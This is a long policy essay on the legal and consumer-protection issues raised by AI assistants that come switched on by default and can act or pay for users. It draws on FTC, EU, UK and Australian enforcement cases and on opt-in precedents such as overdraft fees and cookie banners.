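Suppose a decorator sends the user of the email assistant a $900 invoice meant for a neighbour, and the assistant pays it with the user's debit card. The user owed nothing, so the decorator should normally return the money. Who bears the loss becomes a serious question if the decorator has gone bankrupt or was a fraudster.

| Possible source of repayment | User had turned payments on | Payments were on by default |
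|---|---|---|
| Seller | Should return the money | Should return the money |
| US bank | Probably owes nothing | Arguably owes most or all of it |
| EU bank | Owes a refund unless the user consented to the payment | The same, but consent is harder to prove |
| Software provider | Depends on instructions, terms and records | Has no instruction from the user to rely on |

In the United States, either the user or the bank could bear almost all of the $900 loss. If the payment was unauthorised, the user loses at most $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, or $500 if they report it within 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. The bank has to prove authorisation. If the user furnished the card and granted authority, they lose the whole $900. According to *New Reg E Liability* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, banks can also be liable for an "incorrect"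 transfer. That term more naturally describes a bank sending the wrong amount than a bank accurately carrying out a mistaken instruction.

The dispute between the user and the software provider is the least settled. According to Goodwin, American courts would have to decide it case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A provider has a good defence if the user chose "pay invoices under $1,000", but if the provider itself turned on payments, it can rely only on its terms of service, which may disclaim liability.

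In the EU, a provider may change a digital service in this way only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, and the provider must clearly inform the consumer. A provider that fails to do so breaks the rules, but national law determines whether it owes compensation. Rida mentions that EU product liability law now expressly covers software. That law would not help here, because it covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss.

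When the assistant is on by default, legal risk tends to shift away from the user, because the bank and the provider have less evidence that the user authorized the payment. The user still has to notice the payment and dispute it in time. Someone who discovers the assistant and leaves it on will find it harder to dispute the next payment. Turning it off may not be enough, since under Regulation E the user has to tell the bank that the provider may no longer make transfers.

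Card networks are trying to create better evidence. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A default-on assistant would struggle to meet these requirements because the user has given no instruction to authenticate. Compliance also does not prevent a user from suing the provider for exceeding its authority.

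### Proposals for reform

Busch proposes reforming EU law in stages. Lawmakers would first clarify how existing rules apply to agents, including how an agent can acknowledge an obligation to pay. Later, they would build requirements such as the order button into the technical protocols through which agents trade. Busch also suggests that agents might need a person to confirm again for transactions above a certain value or for certain types of product. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, published the paper, but the proposals are Busch's own. Busch wrote before the European Commission proposed new duties for agents that make contracts.

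In *Consumer Agents*, the American law professor Van Loo is more concerned that large businesses block tools that could help consumers. He uses "consumer agent" for any third party that helps people in a market, including human estate agents and AI shopping assistants. Some laws already require dominant companies to share data with such agents, and Van Loo wants to build on them. He also suggests imposing a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first, on some consumer agents. Another of his models is the credit card dispute, in which the card company must investigate and can withhold payment from the merchant in the meantime.

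Busch and Van Loo both want to stop agents from secretly serving someone else, although Busch discusses disclosure and "loyalty by design" rather than a fiduciary duty. They differ more over when to protect the consumer. Busch concentrates on the agent's design and the moment of purchase, whereas Van Loo's credit card model applies after the purchase. A $500 confirmation threshold would prevent the loss from the $900 invoice if the user read the prompt. It would not catch smaller payments, even for users who never chose to have an assistant that could spend their money. A duty of loyalty would add little, because the assistant did not favour anyone. A dispute process could return the user's money, but someone else would have to bear the loss, and Busch leaves open how to divide it between consumer, provider and seller.

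## Consumer-law enforcement against manipulative design

Consumer protection law covers how a company treats its customers as a whole, whereas a contract dispute settles who pays for one wrong purchase. A public agency can enforce consumer protection law even when each customer has lost too little to sue. The general rules rarely mention default settings, so an agency usually has to show that the company misled people, put improper pressure on them, or caused harm they could not avoid. Agencies have won large sums over unwanted charges this way, but they have hardly tested the rules on a free feature that a company openly turns on for everyone.

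### The American tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Either is enough to make a practice unlawful.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. If the vendor of the email assistant describes its update as "smarter search" and leaves out that the assistant can pay invoices, the omission is probably deceptive. A deception case is much weaker if a prominent notice explains that the assistant will pay invoices until the user turns it off, even though many users will not read the notice.

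Congress wrote the unfairness test into the Act in 1994. It has three parts:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In the invented example used earlier, the email assistant makes 970 unwanted payments a week. If they average $100, users lose $97,000 a week before any refunds, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Users who do not know that the assistant can pay have no reasonable way to avoid the loss. The vendor would point to the bills the assistant paid on time. The FTC could reply that asking users before the first payment would preserve most of that benefit. The third part of the test therefore depends on whether one compares the assistant with no assistant or with the same assistant plus a request for permission.

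A narrower statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, covers "negative options" sold online. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines these as sales terms under which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. Automatic renewals are the most familiar kind. The seller must clearly disclose the material terms before collecting billing details and get the customer's express informed consent before charging them. The seller must also provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

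ROSCA gives the FTC more financial leverage than Section 5. Each ROSCA violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088 (the 2025 maximum), while a first violation of Section 5 alone generally brings none. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's usual way of obtaining refunds in Section 5 cases. The FTC can still seek them, but normally only after an administrative case, and only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. ROSCA would cover the email assistant if it came with a free trial that turned into a paid plan, but not if it stayed free, no matter how many messages it sent.

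### The European and British tests

An agency enforcing the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can first check the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as demanding payment for unrequested products, the practice at issue in the Wind and Vodafone case. If nothing on the list fits, the agency considers whether the practice is misleading, through what the trader says or omits, or aggressive, meaning that it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. A more general clause covers other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' behaviour.

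Outside the blacklist, the agency must usually show that the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying, keeping or cancelling a service. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about insurance sold alongside loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. The standard therefore may not rule out complaints from people who never opened the settings. An agency could use research on defaults as evidence, though it would still have to show that the company's particular design affected decisions.

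The UK kept much the same tests and moved them into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide whether a company has broken these rules, and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, applies these rules to AI agents. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for what an agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. The business should monitor the agent, act quickly when it goes wrong, and train it to obtain any consent the law requires. The statute behind the guidance is legally binding, but the guidance itself is not, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out.

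Most of the CMA's examples concern a business using an agent to deal with its customers, such as a shop that automates refunds. None concerns an agent that is on by default in the customer's own software. The closest is a service that asks people for their preferences and then finds them deals. It must disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. The principle of responsibility could still matter to the vendor of the email assistant, who could not escape a consumer-law case by blaming the model for an unexpected payment. But the principle does not determine whether the vendor may turn payments on by default.

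### When a default becomes a dark pattern

Researchers often use "dark pattern" more broadly than the law does. The paper *Imposing AI*, for example, compares 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI features, collected from 53 programs over four months, with a published classification of deceptive designs. It places features that are active by default and hard to turn off under "Bad Defaults", a category for settings that are not in users' best interests.

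In some of the examples, the company did more than turn an AI feature on by default. It also made the feature harder to refuse or easier to start by accident. Notion, a program for notes and databases, added an AI summary field to new databases. A menu let users delete other fields but only "ignore" this one. Pressing the space bar could also start Notion's AI assistant by accident, while other commands required a slash. Other programs let users refuse an AI feature only with phrases such as "maybe later".

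The researchers did not measure how common each design was, because their examples came from their own software, acquaintances and an open call on social media. They also judged users' best interests partly by AI's environmental impact, which many users and most consumer agencies would weigh differently. They concluded that the patterns are not deceptive in themselves, since users know they are using AI and suffer no immediate damage such as an unintended purchase. This reasoning does not apply to agentic features, because an assistant that pays invoices can cause such damage without the user knowing that it has acted.

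An Italian case shows how a court may treat a default on its own. In 2018 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, fined Facebook €10 million. Half of the fine was for misleading people about the commercial use of their data. The other half was for preselecting the broadest permission to exchange data with other websites and apps, which the AGCM considered an aggressive practice. A court in Rome annulled the second half in 2020. It found that no data moved until the user had taken further steps with each app, so the preselection had not put undue pressure on anyone. Italy's highest administrative court upheld that result in 2021. A company would find it harder to make this argument about an agent that acts without further steps from the user.

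The table applies the legal tests to different ways of introducing the email assistant. The classifications are matters of judgment because no court has ruled on such a product.

| How the assistant arrives | Likely status |
|---|---|
| It files mail, and users get a clear notice and a simple off switch | Only a default |
| It pays invoices, but the notice mentions only filing | Misleading omission |
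| Users can turn it off only by starting to close their account | Dark pattern, because it obstructs refusal |
| The user clicks "No thanks" and parts of it run anyway | Deceptive |
| It pays invoices, and users get a clear notice and a simple off switch | Uncertain, and probably a question of unfairness |

The last row matters most for agentic features. In that case, the company has told the truth and made refusal easy, so the agency would have to argue that users cannot reasonably avoid a harm disclosed in a notice that few of them read.

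### Charges the customer never approved

The FTC's cases over children's purchases are the closest precedents for software that spends users' money without their approval. In each case, a parent had linked a card to an app store, and a child then bought virtual goods inside a game.

After someone entered a password on an Apple device, further purchases went through without it for 15 minutes. Apple did not explain this to parents on the password screen, or make clear there that entering the password would approve a purchase. One customer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. The FTC treated the charges as unfair, and Apple settled in January 2014. It agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, obtain express informed consent before charging for in-app purchases, and let customers withdraw that consent for future charges.

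Google at first required no password for such purchases. In 2012 it added a password prompt, but didn't tell parents that entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes. Google settled a similar unfairness case in September 2014, agreeing to refund at least $19 million and to meet the same requirement for express consent.

Amazon went to court over its handling of in-app purchases. It launched them in November 2011 without requiring a password. In March 2012 it began requiring one for single charges above $20, but a child could still make any number of smaller purchases. In a later version, entering a password opened a window of 15 minutes to an hour during which further purchases did not require one. In April 2016 a federal judge found the practice unfair, reasoning in part that parents could not be expected to anticipate charges in an app advertised as free. The judge declined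 to order a redesign because Amazon had already changed its process. The parties dropped their appeals a year later, making more than $70 million of charges eligible for refunds.

In all three cases, the FTC distinguished between giving a company a card and approving a particular charge. The email assistant would skip the same approval if it paid with a card the user had saved for something else. Amazon's $20 threshold also shows the risk of standing permissions that limit each payment but not the total.

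FTC commissioner Joshua Wright dissented from the Apple settlement. He argued that the window for making purchases without re-entering a password saved most customers effort, that only a tiny share had complained, and that the FTC had not properly weighed the benefit against the harm. The majority replied that Apple could have kept the window and told people about it. That is a good answer if a short notice would have worked, and the order left Apple free to design one. Wright's objection is stronger where the only effective remedy is to interrupt every user.

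The FTC applied the same theory more directly to interface design in its case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Players could buy an item with a single button press, and some did so by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview the item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without any action by the cardholder. Epic made refunds hard to find and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC alleged that the charges and the lockouts were unfair. Under a settlement announced in December 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, obtain affirmative consent before charging, and stop locking accounts over disputed charges.

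A parallel case against Epic is the best American precedent for challenging a default that doesn't charge users money. *Fortnite* had voice and text chat on by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers, some of whom bullied or harassed them. The FTC called the default settings unfair, and Epic had to turn chat off for children and teenagers unless they, or a parent for younger children, turned it on. Epic also paid $275 million for violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, so we can't tell what the penalty for the default alone would have been. The injuries were serious and the users were young. It would be much harder to show substantial injury to an adult whose assistant sends an awkward reply.

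### Enrolled after saying no

In February 2010, Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Gmail users saw a screen that let them try Buzz or go to their inbox. The FTC alleged that Google enrolled people in some features even if they chose the inbox, and that the link for turning off Buzz did not fully remove them from it. It also alleged that Google did not adequately tell people who joined that Buzz could publicly list the contacts they emailed most.

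The FTC alleged that Google had deceived users by offering a choice that did not work as described, and by using Gmail data for a social network despite promising to ask before using it for a new purpose. The settlement, announced in March 2011, involved no payment to the FTC. Google had to set up a privacy programme with independent audits for 20 years. It also had to get users' express affirmative consent before changing a product in a way that shared their information with third parties contrary to its earlier promises.

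Buzz resembles a default-on agent more closely than the purchase cases do, because it arrived in an update to a free email service and disclosed information on its users' behalf. The order created something close to an opt-in rule for certain updates. But the rule applied to only one company and depended on what that company had promised, so a similar rule would constrain a vendor less if it had promised less.

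### Amazon Prime and the unfinished subscription rule

The FTC sued Amazon again in June 2023, this time over Prime, its paid membership. At checkout, a prominent button offered free shipping and enrolled the customer in Prime, while the link to decline was less visible. To cancel online, a member had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon simplified it shortly before the FTC sued.

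The FTC relied on Section 5 and ROSCA. On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The jury would have decided whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancellation was simple. Amazon settled on 25 September without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms during enrolment, and make cancelling as easy as joining. An independent supervisor would check the refunds.

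In October 2024 the FTC had tried to turn similar requirements into a general rule, known as "click to cancel". A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, before its main provisions took effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the law requires for expensive rules. The decision restored the original 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that this rule covers only "prenotification plans". Under these plans, a seller announces each item in advance and sends it unless the customer declines, as some book clubs used to do.

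The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with a request for comments, which closed on 13 April. It reported more than 100,000 complaints in five years, according to Orrick's *FTC requests feedback on potential amendments to negative option rule* (2026). But the FTC included no draft rule in the notice and asked whether a new rule was necessary, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) lists no further action as a possible outcome. No proposal appears to have followed, so the FTC still depends mainly on ROSCA.

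Since 1 October, New York City has required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. The UK's new subscription rules are not due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

### Microsoft and the cost of Copilot

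The main consumer-agency cases of 2026 about AI added by default concern Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans and raised their prices. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the annual price for customers who let their subscriptions renew rose from A$109 to A$159 on the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 on the Family plan.

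Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers of the change in two emails and a blog post. The ACCC alleges that these gave customers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan with the same features as before, no Copilot and the old price. To find it, a subscriber had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC says it learned of the plan largely from customers who had started to cancel.

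The ACCC's case against Microsoft relies on Australia's general ban on misleading conduct and on specific bans on false claims about prices, the need for a product, and customers' rights (Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*). The ACCC does not argue that Microsoft needed permission to add Copilot. If the emails had clearly offered the Classic plan, Microsoft could have moved everyone who did nothing to the more expensive plan without facing this particular case.

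Ten days after the suit, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025). A copy of the email posted on Microsoft Learn (2025) shows that customers who moved to the Classic plan by 31 December 2025 would be refunded the price difference. Those who did nothing would stay on the Copilot plan, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The remedy therefore had the same default as the original change, and customers who ignored the first emails may well have ignored the refund email too.

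By July 2026 Microsoft had filed its defence. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft admits that the emails and the first blog post did not mention the Classic plan. It argues that subscribers expect software to evolve, and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep departing customers rather than a standard alternative. It adds that the emails told people how to manage their subscriptions, and that a second blog post, in January 2025, described the plan. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because a message that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by leaving out a cheaper one. That seems right about the emails, but the argument about evolving software could matter more in a case about a free agentic feature, with no price rise to disclose. The court has not yet given judgment.

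Other agencies have reacted differently to similar facts. Italy's AGCM opened a case in June 2026 over how Microsoft communicated the increase (Zazoom, *Microsoft 365 più caro con l'intelligenza artificiale di Copilot Agcm apre un'istruttoria*, 2026). The UK's CMA opened an investigation on 27 July, has made no finding, and will give an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). In the UK, a Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint about the same practice, according to Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation.

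The CMA's notice refers to its older powers under the Enterprise Act 2002, probably because the conduct began in January 2025, before its new powers took effect. Under the older law, the CMA has to ask a court for an order and cannot impose the 10 per cent fine itself.

### The gap around free, disclosed actions

Enforcement works best when customers have been charged, because a charge provides a measurable injury, a list of affected customers and an obvious remedy. Agencies can also act against hidden alternatives, as in the Microsoft case, because they can compare what the company told people with what it offered. They can act against designs that make refusal difficult by counting the clicks, as the FTC did with Prime.

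Suppose a free email assistant is on by default, the vendor announces it clearly, and one click turns it off. It then sends a user's salary details to the wrong colleague. The vendor has deceived nobody and charged nothing. The FTC could argue that this was unfair, but its unfairness policy statement says that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily count as substantial injury. In Europe, an agency would need to connect the default to a decision by the consumer, which is difficult because the consumer made none. The colleague who received the message was not the vendor's customer for the purposes of consumer law.

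Customers are also more likely to complain about money, because they can spot an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement but get no monthly list of the messages an assistant filed or sent. One private lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*, filed in California in November 2025, does challenge a free feature that was turned on by default. It alleges that Google turned on its Gemini assistant in Gmail and its chat and meeting programs without users' consent. The claim relies on a state law against intercepting communications, which suggests that the lawyers thought they had a better chance under privacy law than under consumer law.

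### Delay and deterrence

Software can change several times before an agency finishes its case about the first version. The table gives approximate dates for cases with a reasonably clear start.

| Case | Practice under way | Agency sued or announced settlement | Case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Buzz | February 2010 | March 2011 | October 2011 |
| Google in-app purchases | March 2011 | September 2014 | December 2014 |
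| Amazon in-app purchases | November 2011 | July 2014 | April 2017 |
| Amazon Prime | By June 2019 | June 2023 | September 2025 |
| Microsoft in Australia | October 2024 | October 2025 | Pending |

Even the quickest case took more than a year, and the contested ones against Amazon took over five. Refunds can take even longer. Epic's customers received their first payments in December 2024, two years after the settlement. Such delays are tolerable when the harm is lost money, which a company can return later with little lost, but enforcement this slow is less useful when the harm is a deleted archive or a published message.

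Amazon's $1 billion civil penalty was the largest ever for breaking an FTC rule, but the penalty and refunds together came to $2.5 billion, about a day and a half of the company's 2024 revenue. The refunds averaged about $43 for each of an estimated 35 million customers, less than four months of Prime at the US price of $139 a year. Some of those customers presumably used and valued the membership, so $43 may be fair compensation on average. To deter a company, though, a penalty must exceed the expected gain by enough to offset the chance that nobody sues. Outsiders do not know how much the disputed designs earned, so they cannot tell whether this penalty was large enough.

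Repeat cases suggest that enforcement does not always deter the companies it targets. Amazon was already using a confusing cancellation process for Prime while it was still fighting a case over unapproved in-app charges. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, for violating the Buzz order by misrepresenting how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser. Both examples involve very large companies, and they don't show how many other companies changed a design after reading about the cases.

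Australia's maximum penalties are higher. For each breach, the court can impose up to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the conduct, or, if it cannot determine the benefit, 30 per cent of turnover during the period. If all 2.7 million subscribers paid the annual increase, Microsoft would have collected an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in a year, and three times that is A$324 million to A$405 million. The benefit attributable to the emails must be smaller, however, because many customers would have accepted Copilot anyway. The suit led Microsoft to offer refunds within days, long before any penalty.

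### Judging cases or fixing the design

There is a reasonable argument for letting agencies judge practices one at a time. Defaults can help people, and findings about their effects vary so much that a ban would catch many harmless defaults. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, similarly says that subscriptions can reduce transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*). A general ban on deception also still applies when AI agents deal directly with each other, while rules about order buttons are poorly suited to those dealings.

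Rulemaking is not necessarily faster than enforcement. The FTC began work on its subscription rule in 2019 and finished it in 2024, but a court struck it down in 2025, and the agency was asking preliminary questions again in 2026. Over the same period, the FTC investigated Amazon, sued it and settled the case.

But when each case is judged separately, the first company to try a new design risks little, at least under Section 5 of the FTC Act, where a first violation generally brings no fine. Honest vendors are also left unsure what is allowed. For example, an email company can't tell from a case about virtual pets whether its assistant may pay a £20 invoice by default.

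ROSCA is itself a fixed rule, so the choice is less stark than it looks. It prohibits the charge unless the seller first takes certain steps, but it leaves the seller to design them, down to the colour of a button and the number of screens. In the Prime case, the FTC won its clearest victory before trial on the most mechanical step, the requirement to disclose the terms before taking billing details. A jury had not yet decided the questions that called for more judgment, whether consent was informed and cancelling was simple, when Amazon settled.

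## What happened when earlier markets required opt-in

A regulator can require opt-in from the start instead of judging designs one at a time. American bank regulators did this for overdraft fees, EU lawmakers for cookies, and Apple for iPhone apps that track their users. In each market, companies that had profited from the old arrangement then tried to get people to opt in. None of these rules concerned software that acts for its users, but the vendor of an email assistant would have a similar reason to seek permission.

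### Overdraft fees on American bank cards

An overdraft occurs when a bank pays a transaction that exceeds the customer's balance. In the 2000s, most American banks automatically covered overdrafts on card purchases and cash withdrawals and charged a fee each time, typically about $27. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, calculates that a $27 fee for covering $20 for two weeks equals an annual interest rate of 3,520 per cent.

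The Federal Reserve amended Regulation E so that, from summer 2010, a bank could charge overdraft fees on ATM and one-time debit card transactions only if the customer had opted in. The bank had to describe the fee in a separate notice and offer the same account terms to customers who refused. The rule did not cover cheques or recurring payments, which customers more often wanted the bank to honour. Opting in once gave the bank standing permission to charge the fees on later card transactions. The Federal Reserve expected most people to keep the new default, and cited Madrian and Shea's pension study as evidence.

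*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) argues that the pension comparison overlooked the banks' incentives. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when staff stay enrolled, whereas banks stood to lose much of an estimated $20 billion a year in fees on card and cash-machine overdrafts. Fewer than 10 per cent of customers paid 84 per cent of all fees for overdrafts and returned payments, so a bank could protect most of this fee income by persuading a small group to opt in.

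The CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) measured the result at a set of large banks.

| Accounts | Share opted in |
|---|---|
| All accounts, end of 2011 | 16.1 per cent |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 22.3 per cent |
| No overdrafts or returned payments in early 2010 | 11.3 per cent by the end of 2010 |
| More than ten in early 2010 | 44.7 per cent by the end of 2010 |

Most customers kept the default, but those who paid the most were the least likely to keep it. Among the heaviest users, the opt-in rate averaged 66 per cent at the two banks with the highest rates and 16 per cent at the two with the lowest. Customers may have differed between banks, but a gap of 50 percentage points suggests that sales methods mattered too. The study did not cover a representative sample of banks, and a trade association of community banks reported an average opt-in rate of about 60 per cent among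 members that offered the service.

### How banks obtained a yes

Willis describes banks that phoned frequent overdrafters, placed staff beside cash machines, and blocked online banking until the customer chose whether to opt in. Some advertised before the rule took effect, with slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection", which made the new default look like a loss. The regulators' model form also helped the banks, because it had a box for each answer and so implied that customers had to act even to stay out.

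*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. TCF National Bank* (2017), a complaint against a Minnesota-based bank, contains unusually direct evidence about the timing of opt-in requests. According to the complaint, TCF estimated that the opt-in rule put $182 million of annual revenue at risk. It offered branch managers bonuses of up to $7,000, and some regional managers later set an 80 per cent opt-in target for new accounts. In a pilot, 33 per cent of customers agreed when they could decide while looking at the required notice. When staff asked later, among other terms that customers had to accept, 77 per cent agreed. TCF adopted the second approach, and about 66 per cent of its customers had opted in by mid-2014.

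The bank disputed these allegations, saying its disclosures "clearly informed customers about their choice", as Banking Exchange's *CFPB sues TCF for overdraft program* reports. It settled in 2018 and agreed to pay $25 million in restitution, according to the CFPB's *TCF National Bank*. If the pilot figures are right, moving the question away from the notice raised agreement by 44 percentage points, about as much as changing a default did in some well-known studies.

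Many customers also misunderstood what they were accepting. In a survey by an advocacy group, described in the Center for Responsible Lending's *Survey finds low opt-in rate, high number of misperceptions*, 60 per cent of those who opted in said an important reason was to avoid a fee for a declined card, although no such fee existed. Almost half said they had agreed partly to stop the bank from asking. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call this kind of departure from a default "uninformed opt-out". They argue that people can be more likely to leave a default when the choice is hard to understand.

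### Whether the overdraft rule worked

Frequent overdrafters may have opted in because they wanted the service. Sarin takes this possibility seriously, since someone with no cheaper credit may prefer a fee to a declined payment. But Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017), in *Data Point*, found that many got little in return for the fees. They compared frequent overdrafters who opted in with those who did not, using data from several large banks in 2011 and 2012. The two groups had almost identical median credit scores and balances. The typical customer who opted in made only four more overdrafts a year but paid $442 more in fees.

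Low and colleagues think the timing of card payments explains much of this difference. A bank may approve a purchase when the account holds enough money, then settle it after another payment has emptied the account. The bank can charge a fee for that purchase only if the customer has opted in, so customers who opt in pay for a transaction the bank would have approved anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were knowingly buying access to credit.

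Among the heaviest overdraft users, customers who did not opt in paid $453 less in fees per account in the second half of 2010 than in the first, while those who opted in paid $107 less. The CFPB treats the difference, about $347, as a better estimate of the rule's effect than the full $453, because some people would have had fewer overdrafts after an unusually bad half-year anyway. This figure may still be too high if people who expected more overdrafts were more likely to opt in.

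Sarin and Willis draw opposite conclusions from similar revenue figures. Sarin considers the rule a success and notes that banks' service charges on deposit accounts fell by 14 per cent in the following year. Willis cites an estimate that overdraft revenue fell by less than 15 per cent, and concludes that the rule largely failed the frequent overdrafters it was meant to protect. Both totals include fees the rule did not cover, so they understate any fall in card fees. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, considers it unclear how much of the fall came from the rule rather than the economic recovery.

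Willis's verdict seems too harsh, because 55 per cent of the heaviest users in the CFPB's study had not opted in. But the rule did least for the customers banks had most reason to pursue. Willis expects a protective default to fail when a firm opposes it and can reach the customer, and when customers find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. Confusion and the lack of a settled preference normally make people stay with a default, but they work against it when a motivated seller is there to suggest an answer.

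Limiting fees can reduce companies' incentive to seek opt-in, as happened with credit cards. Since 2010, American card issuers have needed customers to opt in before charging them for exceeding their credit limit. Other rules effectively capped the fee at about $35 a month, and most issuers decided that seeking consent was not worth the cost. In December 2024 the CFPB tried to limit overdraft fees at large banks to $5 or the bank's costs, but Congress overturned the rule before it took effect (Congressional Research Service, *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule*, 2025). Banks' revenue from overdrafts and returned payments had already fallen by nearly half between 2020 and 2023, as some banks cut or dropped the fees. Customers therefore paid less even though the opt-in rule had not changed.

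Checking whether customers had agreed also took years. The CFPB reported in *Improper Overdraft Opt-In Practices* (2024) that some banks could not prove that customers had opted in before charging them. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but Regulation E still requires consent.

### Cookie banners in Europe

Websites in the EU need consent for most advertising cookies, and they benefit from getting it because advertisers generally pay more to reach someone they can identify. The website, or a company that supplies ready-made banners, also designs the consent request.

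Early experiments showed how much the design of a consent notice mattered. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the notice shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. People were more likely to respond when the notice was at the lower left of the screen. They were more likely to accept tracking when given a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. When the categories started unticked, only about 0.1 per cent of visitors allowed all of them. Many visitors ignored the notice, so this figure doesn't show how many objected to tracking. It also comes from a single website, whose visitors may not be typical.

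*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used consent banners from five large suppliers. Only 11.8 per cent met three basic conditions: visitors had to consent by an explicit act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. The researchers then tested common designs on 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. With so few participants, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a website that wants more visitors to consent has a reason to hide the button.

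These experiments covered banners from the first two years of the GDPR. Regulators have since acted against many of the designs, and Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe in 2022 after the French fine described earlier. But a visible button does not guarantee that a refusal works. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used software to operate the notices on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU (*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, 2024). Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4 per cent probably collected their data even after they refused. The software had to infer the purpose of each cookie, so it may have misjudged some sites, but errors would have to be very common for the problem to be small.

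Regulators have also found problems with how websites handle cookie consent. In January 2025 the UK's ICO said it had raised concerns with 134 of the country's 200 most visited websites, and planned to extend its checks to the top 1,000. In September 2025 the French authority fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its site still placed and read cookies after visitors had clicked to refuse them.

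People who refuse cookies can also be asked again more often, since accepting usually ends the requests. The French authority considers it good practice for sites to remember either answer for six months, but someone who regularly clears their cookies may delete the record of their refusal and see the banner again the next day. Legiscope, a privacy-software company, estimated in 2024 that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on cookie banners. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each person sees about 1,020 banners a year and spends five seconds on each.

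Some companies charge people who refuse to opt in. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users to either accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, initially €9.99 a month on the web. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the EU's law on dominant digital platforms, because the offer did not give users a less personalised but otherwise equivalent free service.

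### Apple's tracking prompt

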